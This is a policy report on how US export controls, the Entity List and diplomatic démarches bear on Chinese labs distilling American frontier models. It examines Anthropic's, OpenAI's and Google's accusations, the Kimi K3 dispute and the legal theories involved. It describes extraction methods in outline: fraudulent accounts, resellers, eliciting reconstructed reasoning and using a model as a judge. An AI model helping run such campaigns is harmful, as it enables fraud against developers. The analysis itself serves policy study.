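# Export controls and diplomatic pressure as tools for protecting American frontier AI models from foreign replication

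## What is being protected and what powers the government has

Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power. More recently it has also sought to keep foreign companies from reproducing the most capable American AI models. It has two kinds of tools for this, export controls and diplomatic pressure. Export controls legally forbid anyone to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without permission. Diplomatic pressure consists of requests, warnings and offers to other governments, whose help Washington wants because chips and computing services often reach Chinese firms through third countries.

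### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical threshold. The American companies most concerned are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and Google (Gemini).

Developers build a frontier AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, which adjust a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until the model gives good answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how openly developers should release advanced models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone who has it and the computers to run it can use the model or retrain it for another purpose without the developer's consent.

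Most customers never hold that file. They use an application programming interface (API) to send prompts over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider runs. The developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts and refuse service to whole countries. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, as it explained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

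Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models like these trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, so the policy is about closed ones. Open weights still matter, though, because if a Chinese lab copies abilities from a closed American model and then publishes its own weights, those abilities are available to everyone and no government can withdraw them.

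### Three routes to replication

A foreign company that wants the abilities of an American frontier model can train its own model, obtain the American model's weights, or learn from that model's answers. Each method requires different resources, and the government has much stronger powers against some methods than others.

Independent training takes data, skilled engineers and a great many advanced chips. It copies nothing in the legal sense, but it can end in a model just as capable, and the oldest of the American controls deal with it. Chips are the scarce input for Chinese labs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. The same article puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American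 ones at about seven months since 2023. Chip controls work by holding down the number of chips that Chinese firms can buy. A firm can also rent time on chips in a data center outside China, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on dual-use exports, issued a rule against that, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Anyone who looks up the rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older texts have "AI". An executive order changed the official term.)

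Obtaining the weights would be the most complete form of copying, since the thief gets the model itself without paying to train it. An intruder might take them over a network, or an employee might carry them out. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a related case from 2024, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Export law has played a limited part in protecting weights. BIS put a license requirement on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, as the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) recounts. A license requirement would do little to stop theft in any case,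 because it governs companies that intend to send their own weights abroad. The main defenses against theft are the company's own security and criminal law.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The copier writes prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as coding or step-by-step reasoning, collects hundreds of thousands of answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Alternatively, it can have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work and use the grades for training. The technique itself is legitimate, and labs routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorized when it violates the terms of the company whose model the copier queries, and the copier often uses accounts opened under false identities. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek,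 Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar accusation on behalf of the government against entities "principally based in China", as PBS reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

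Export laws are weakest against distillation. The regulations define an export mainly as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, but controls written for chips and model weights do not stop a model's answers from leaving. The government has therefore turned to indirect measures. It can punish firms that copy models, share intelligence with the American companies under attack, and ask other governments to help. In June 2026 it also sent an order to Anthropic. A ban on distillation would be hard to enforce because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) therefore argues for punishing industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself.

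Chip controls affect distillation to some degree. Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both independent training and copying. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the argument is only partly right. The stronger model's answers come from servers that the American company pays for. The copier still needs its own chips to train on those answers, so chip limits slow it down, but it needs fewer chips than it would to develop the same skills unaided.

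How much of China's progress comes from distillation is in dispute. Anthropic says that the rapid advances of Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Fedasiuk thinks Washington overrates distillation. He argues that DeepSeek's R1, the cheap reasoning model that alarmed American officials in January 2025, owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that ending distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese labs. The Just Security article, which favors tough sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a given distillation campaign yields. If Fedasiuk is roughly right, a government that shut off distillation would still face capable Chinese competitors and have reason to care about China's access to chips.

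| Route | What the copier needs | Powers that bear on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Many advanced chips, bought or rented | Chip export controls, limits on remote computing, the Entity List | Smuggling and third-country channels |
| Obtaining the weights | A copy of one file | Criminal law, backed by company security; a license requirement existed on paper from January 2025 to November 2026 | Thieves do not apply for licenses |
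| Distillation | Accounts, a flood of prompts, some chips for training | The Entity List and sanctions against the copier, diplomatic requests, chip controls in part | Answers to prompts fall outside chip and weight controls |

### How an export control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes ECRA as one of several statutes through which the United States restricts exports. Under ECRA, BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If an American company wants to sell advanced AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data center, for example, the transaction passes through five steps.

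1. The exporter classifies the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each kind of controlled product has a code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, for instance, and computers containing them under 4A090.

2. The exporter checks whether the sale triggers a license requirement, that is, a rule that this item may not go to this place, use or user unless BIS has approved it first. Any of the three can be the trigger. Malaysia became one for advanced chips on November 19, 2026, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. (Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.) The use can be a trigger too. If the seller knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, the sale needs a license wherever the data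 center stands.

3. The exporter applies to BIS, unless one of the standing permissions that the regulations call license exceptions covers the sale. The duty does not end with the first sale. A "reexport" from Malaysia to another country can need its own license, and so can a "transfer (in-country)", in which the chips stay put and the user or the use changes.

4. BIS grants the license or refuses it, following a review policy that it has published for that kind of case. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant will almost certainly lose, while under "case-by-case" review it has a real chance. A change in this one setting can open or shut a market without any change to the list of controlled goods. BIS made such a change in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which, as Just Security describes it, moved sales of Nvidia's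 H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese commercial buyers from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

5. The government punishes violations, with civil penalties, criminal ones or both. The Commerce Department has exclusive responsibility for investigating and enforcing them, according to GAO. ECRA also allows its officials to work abroad, where they check buyers before a license issues and inspect shipments after they arrive. They are supposed to respect the host country's laws as they do so, which gives the host government a good deal of say over how well the inspections go.

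The system relies on private companies for much of its operation. The exporter classifies the product, looks into the customer and decides whether to apply for a license, and several of the requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination or use. A buyer using a plausible front company may therefore get the chips without the seller seeing a reason to ask questions.

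### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Entity List is one of two devices that extend these controls beyond a list of goods and countries. It names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US items without a license. According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau first published the list in February 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which organizations to add. The standard of proof is low, requiring only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A firm need not have broken any export rule, or even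 have handled American goods. The government could therefore list a lab for distilling an American model without showing that the lab had ever bought a forbidden chip. BIS listed the Chinese AI company Zhipu in January 2025 on a different ground, that its work advanced China's military modernization.

BIS usually reviews export license applications for a listed firm with a presumption of denial. The listing restricts only what goes to the firm, so an American company may still do business with it in other ways, although BIS treats every such transaction as a red flag. A listing does not by itself cut off computing power that the firm rents through intermediaries abroad. The firm can also avoid the restrictions through separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones.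 It then suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, during a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. Factories in Asia make most of the world's advanced chips, and a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is such a product or has a major component that is. A chip from a Taiwanese factory that depends on American chipmaking equipment can therefore fall under American law even if it never enters the United States. This does not by itself prohibit a sale, but the seller must check the chip's classification, destination, use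 and user, as with an American chip. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to sales to any destination. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 even as it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How a démarche differs

A démarche is a formal statement of position or request that one government delivers to another. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2005), governments usually use démarches to persuade or inform a foreign government or to gather information from it, and may also use them to protest. The State Department normally sends instructions for a démarche by diplomatic cable, an internal message that tells an embassy what to say and to whom. It sent one such cable in April 2026 about the copying of American models.

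A démarche imposes no legal obligation. The American exporter in the Malaysian example commits an offense if it ships without a license, but the Malaysian foreign ministry breaks no rule if it declines or ignores an American diplomat's request to watch for chip smuggling. A démarche is faster to use than an export control and can cover more kinds of conduct, because nobody has to draft a regulation or fit the conduct to a product code. A diplomat can raise distillation as easily as chips.

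A diplomatic request carries more weight when the government receiving it knows what might follow. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider subjecting them to import restrictions, new license requirements on chips and a lower standing in the export control system.

### Timeline

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make them.
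- October 17, 2023: BIS tightens both restrictions.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, on worldwide chip exports and some closed model weights.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 10, 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- January 15, 2026: BIS eases license review for certain advanced chips bound for China.
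- February 23, 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.
- April 23, 2026: Kratsios accuses mainly China-based entities of "industrial-scale" distillation.
- July 21, 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions on Chinese labs that built models on "theft", as Fedasiuk recounts.
- November 19, 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

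## Establishing that a model has been copied

To support a complaint to a foreign government about a copied model, American officials need to show that a company trained its model on an American model's outputs, that the outputs made a real difference, and that taking them was wrong. There is fairly good public evidence that several Chinese companies trained on such outputs. There is much less evidence of how much this helped them, and whether it was wrong depends on which law one applies.

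### Did it happen?

The best evidence is in the American companies' server logs. The logs show which account sent a prompt, when, and from what network address, so a company can count exchanges and try to tie the accounts to a particular lab. The company cannot see what the lab did with the answers. Outsiders sometimes look for traces in the suspect model instead, such as a Chinese chatbot identifying itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any lab that trains on web pages will include some of it in its training data.

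Anthropic's disclosure of February 23 is the most detailed company account. Of the 16 million exchanges, MiniMax made more than 13 million, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek a little over 150,000, or about 1 percent. Anthropic tied the accounts to the labs through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The case against MiniMax is the strongest because Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax shifted nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

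Anthropic published its conclusions but not its logs, so readers have to trust the attribution of a company that competes with the accused labs. The total of 24,000 accounts may also overstate the number devoted to copying, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Even perfect logs would prove only that the labs collected answers. Readers would still have to infer that the labs trained on them, though the inference is easy because it is hard to think of another reason to send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

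Anthropic has since reported larger campaigns. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which the company accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to ThePrint, the company was by then accusing seven China-based labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

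In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees used intermediaries and unauthorized resellers to get around its access restrictions, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. In the passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, OpenAI said only that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill American models. The company had made a similar charge in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, and declined to give details when Fortune (2025) asked about its evidence.

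When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said the underlying base model had learned from web pages that could contain AI-written answers. In written testimony to the same House committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to DeepSeek's own description of using external data to improve R1. But that data need not have come from an American model, and outsiders would need DeepSeek's training data to find out whether it did.

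Google's report, also from February 12, offers weaker evidence of a Chinese campaign. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes one operation of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it spotted the operation in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers "all over the world" and named no Chinese lab. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its frontier models from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

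The White House took up the accusation on April 23 in a memo from Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies. The memo added the government's authority but hardly any public evidence. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that the government had information indicating that foreign entities were running these campaigns, but he did not include it. Defense One notes that he named no companies. An embassy could cite the memo to show that Washington took the problem seriously, but a skeptical host government would have learned little from it that the companies had not already published.

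#### The September advisory and its dates

The fullest official accusation came on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (which BIS had blacklisted as Zhipu). They wrote that the six had extracted "billions of tokens" (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. They listed the American models queried and the skills sought for most of the firms, but their section on attribution gave few figures for the volume of activity and did not explain how they had linked it to each firm.

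Some of the details do not fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The release dates of most of those models are a matter of public record:

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 26, 2024 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 20, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 24, 2025 |
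| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 |

At least eight of the twelve came out after the original V3 and R1, so those two models cannot have learned from them unless DeepSeek had access before release. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the stated period, because they came out in August and September, too late to count as mid-year. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and more models in the V3 series later that year, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns and model versions into one account. If so, the charge could still be right in substance, but the dates would be wrong.

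The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 appeared, though the claim could fit a later update to M2. The Moonshot list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google product. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away under a license that lets anyone build on it. These errors don't show that the companies are innocent, but an accused company would raise them first, and a diplomat should know about them before handing the advisory to a host government.

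#### What Chinese documents show

Chinese documents provide evidence that does not depend on the word of an American company. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports what Reuters found when it went through over 300 documents from China, including research papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and official records. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper, partly by researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents.

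These documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American outputs, since the developers say so themselves. But the examples differ from what Anthropic alleges in that they are small, the researchers published them openly, and most concern smaller models rather than flagship ones. The documents also don't show a state program of copying. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation, largely to make AI cheap enough for factories, but that government documents contain no instruction to companies to distill American models.

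### How much did it help?

Sixteen million exchanges sounds like an enormous amount of data. Anthropic did not publish their length, but suppose that each ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The total is then 16 to 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the exchanges of all three labs together would come to

16 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.1 percent, or 80 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.5 percent

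of the training data for that one model. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would come to about 0.001 to 0.005 percent. If labs simply poured these answers in with everything else, nobody would notice the difference.

Developers would use exchanges with another company's model after pretraining, the stage in which their own model acquires general knowledge by learning to predict the next token across a vast stock of text and code. V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, but training a model afterwards to do particular things well can take only a small amount of good data. One method, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model examples of a task done properly. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples. In the best-known demonstration, in January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1 and greatly improved their reasoning. MiniMax's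 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times that number.

The token count is even less informative for reinforcement learning, which requires a supply of tasks and a reliable judge of the model's attempts. Anthropic says the Chinese labs used Claude for both. A score may take only a few tokens, but a good judge is hard to build for work without a simple right answer, and using an existing one could save a lab months.

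The answers are also cheap. The whole 16 to 80 billion tokens would have cost about $240,000 to $1.2 million at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team could save a good answer to one expensive query and train on it many times. The buyer benefits from research that cost the American company far more. The three agencies similarly call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That criticism is fair when someone quotes the figure as the full cost of the model, but DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

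So the data could have mattered a good deal, but it is unclear whether it did. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of the six companies' development, and inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak, because a large campaign shows only that a company thought the data worth having, and a lab would collect cheap data even if it helped only a little. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios himself acknowledged in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities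 of the originals.

A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused lab has the means to run that test on its own model, and it has no reason to publish the outcome. Outsiders can run it on smaller open models to learn what such data can achieve, but that doesn't establish what it did achieve at DeepSeek or Moonshot. An official writing a démarche would do better to claim that distillation saves Chinese labs time and money than that it explains their success, because the first claim is easy to defend.

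### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena preferred K3's front-end coding to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026), and officials began to talk of sanctions.

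The White House had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and said that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In September the three agencies repeated the charge about K3 in firmer terms, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. They gave no figure or dates, so the public case consists of Moonshot's record and the government's assurance.

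Many specialists were unconvinced. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to technical innovations in K3 itself. The skeptics included the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and so was unlikely to oppose the administration reflexively.

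The timing is one reason for doubt. Restrictions cut off access to Fable 5 on June 12, a date inferred from the chronology in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and access returned only on July 1. Moonshot therefore had 15 days to use Fable 5 before K3 appeared, in addition to whatever it had collected before the suspension. Nobody pretrains a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in two weeks, so Fable 5 cannot have been the foundation of K3.

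The dates make heavy dependence on Fable 5 implausible, but Moonshot could still have made late and limited use of it. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that pace, Moonshot could have gathered more than three million in the first five days of July, several times the number of examples that DeepSeek used in its January 2025 demonstration, and still have had ten days for fine-tuning and testing. The schedule would have been tight, but MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that such labs can move fast.

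K3's performance is also hard to interpret, because a high ranking does not prove that a lab copied nothing. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that beats the one it learned from at front-end coding must have learned something elsewhere. But it may have learned from several models, and a lab can start from copied examples and then improve on them with reinforcement learning.

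Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a widely read AI newsletter as thezvi, took a middle position in *On Kimi K3*. He thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable 5, but that this was clearly "nothing close to the whole story". K3 was very large, and he doubted that it performed much better in practice than one would expect of a Kimi model that size. This seems about right, except perhaps on Fable 5. Moonshot could have taken everything it wanted from older Claude models, which it had been querying for months. The White House claimed that K3 learned from Fable 5, which is considerably riskier than claiming only that it learned from Claude.

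### Was it wrongful?

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft. The word covers several legal wrongs, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Breach of terms is the easiest to show. OpenAI, with some exceptions, restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models; Anthropic forbids it without permission; and Google treats unpermitted distillation of Gemini as a violation. But a breach is a private matter between a company and its customer, and the usual remedy is to close the account. Foreign governments have no duty to enforce a California company's terms of service, and suing a Chinese lab would require a court whose judgment the lab had to respect. A lab that bought the model's outputs from a reseller may never have accepted the terms.

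Fraud is a more serious charge and, on Anthropic's account, a well-founded one, because the labs or their agents opened accounts under false identities to obtain a service that the seller had refused them. Fedasiuk's proposal to go after industrial-scale fraud is attractive because the wrong is the deception, so a prosecutor would not have to settle who owns a model's answers. But the charge covers how a lab gained access, not what it did with the answers, and it cannot reach a lab that paid openly or collected answers that other people had posted online. Google's definition of an extraction attack includes copiers with legitimate access, so some of what American companies call an attack would not be fraud.

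Trade-secret theft is harder to establish. Under American law, the information must draw its value from being secret, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the taker must have used improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation but expressly exclude reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. An accused lab would say that it only did reverse engineering, and that a company can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. The companies have a better argument about hidden reasoning. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and the operation it caught was trying to extract the full version. Anthropic, however, says that DeepSeek had Claude imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. The result would be useful for training, but it is a new explanation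 rather than the secret record.

Copyright is the weakest ground for a claim. American courts and the Copyright Office require a human author, so text that a model produced by itself generally has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to the customer. And copyright protects expression, while the copier wants the model's skill. Google wrote that model extraction "effectively represents" a form of intellectual property theft, which stops short of saying that it is theft under the law.

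These distinctions affect diplomacy as well as lawsuits. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. It made no concrete commitments, and the offer may have been only politeness. Still, a complaint about fake accounts is harder to dismiss than one about distillation, because most countries' laws already forbid such conduct, while distillation can be defended as something everybody does.

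China's Commerce Ministry gave that answer publicly the same month. In a statement that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies, and that some already led the world. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly see the charges as a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about Chinese progress.

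The ministry was right about the lack of evidence on K3, since Washington had published almost none. It went too far in extending this criticism to the whole dispute, given what Chinese researchers have written in their own papers. The argument from speed is weak because distillation after pretraining takes little time. The ministry gave no examples to support its countercharge. Even if the countercharge is true, the two cases differ because several leading Chinese labs publish their weights under licenses that allow distillation. DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits it, so an American company can train on R1's answers without breaking the terms or using a false identity.

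A more awkward objection is that if American labs may learn from writers' work without asking, Chinese labs should be free to learn from American models. American labs built their models on books, articles and code, mostly without the authors' consent. In its report on the February accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors.

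One reply is that two wrongs do not make a right, which is true but will not persuade a foreign ministry. Another is that a distiller builds a direct rival to the product it copies, but authors and illustrators say the same of AI companies. The best reply draws on the authors' case against Anthropic. In June 2025 the judge held that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies, and the settlement compensated authors for the piracy. By the same reasoning, training on another model's outputs would be allowed, but using false accounts to obtain them would not. This supports the American companies' complaint about fraud but weakens almost all their other complaints. The remedies also differ, since the authors could sue Anthropic and get paid, while Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything from MiniMax.

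The US government could also base its case on safety instead of property. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the originals from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. If so, the government has a reason to act even if nothing was stolen. But the same reasoning applies to any capable open-weight model without safeguards, including one that a Chinese lab trained independently or one that an American company released.

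## Instructing embassies to warn partner governments

When officials in Washington think the evidence of copying is good enough, they can complain to nearly every government in the world within days. The State Department did so by cable on April 24, 2026, the day after Kratsios's memo. Sending the cable took little time or money, but the department asked very little of partner governments, and there is not much sign that they did anything.

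### From a draft to a foreign ministry

Any agency can propose a démarche, and one about AI might well start in the White House or the Commerce Department. But only the State Department may instruct an embassy to deliver it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), a chapter of its correspondence handbook. One office takes charge, writes the cable and chooses which other offices must approve it, a step diplomats call clearance. If an office objects, the two sides must first try to settle the matter themselves, under the U.S. Department of State's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023). If they fail, the office in charge sends the draft and the objection to someone senior to both.

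A worldwide cable goes to the collective address ALDAC ("all diplomatic and consular posts"). Under the State Department's *How to Use Telegrams* (2007), regional bureaus clear collective cables that require embassies to act, and the Senior Watch Officer in the department's operations center clears anything addressed to ALDAC. Policy messages to Taipei, where the United States has an institute instead of an embassy, also need approval from the department's Taiwan staff. The April cable went out a day after the White House memo, which suggests that officials prepared the two together.

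The instructions should cover the objective, the arguments, background on pitfalls and sensitivities, suggested talking points, and any paper to leave behind. The arguments should include the objections a foreign official is likely to raise, with answers, because a diplomat who can't answer them well is unlikely to be persuasive. For distillation, the predictable objections are that everybody does it, that American labs trained on other people's work, and that the United States hasn't shown proof.

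Unless Washington specifies a rank, the embassy decides who will deliver the message and who in the host government should hear it. An ambassador may call on the foreign minister, or a junior officer may see someone of similar rank. Diplomats can usually put the points in their own words, and they normally leave a written version behind. The embassy then cables back the name, title and response of the official it met, along with any follow-up that seems necessary. Washington therefore learns quickly whether its embassies have delivered the message, but much less about whether anyone acted on it, since officials can promise to look into the matter without doing so.

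### What the April cable asked

Raphael Satter of Reuters reported the cable on the day it was dated, a Friday, so many foreign officials probably read about the warning before an American diplomat delivered it. The department had sent the cable to diplomatic and consular posts around the world and told them to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models". The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three firms that Anthropic had accused in February. The department separately asked its embassy in Beijing to deliver a démarche to the Chinese government.

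Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach" by the US government. The department was thus addressing foreign governments mainly as customers who might soon buy or download such models.

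In the passages that Reuters published, the department did not ask any government to ban a model, stop a company from hosting one, investigate a reseller or share information, and it did not threaten consequences. As the phrase about groundwork suggests, the department was probably preparing for later requests. If Washington later blacklists a lab and wants others to follow, a host government that heard the complaint in April can hardly claim to be surprised. Starting with a mild message is reasonable, but officials tend not to act on a message that gives them nothing to decide.

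Embassies could have asked partner governments to investigate the resellers that supply Chinese labs with American accounts. These resellers need payment methods, network addresses and often a registered company. A government could investigate those on its territory under its own fraud laws, without taking a position on whether distillation is theft. Embassies could also have asked governments to make vendors disclose which model they were selling to a ministry. These requests would have needed more preparation than a general warning, because investigators need names and account records.

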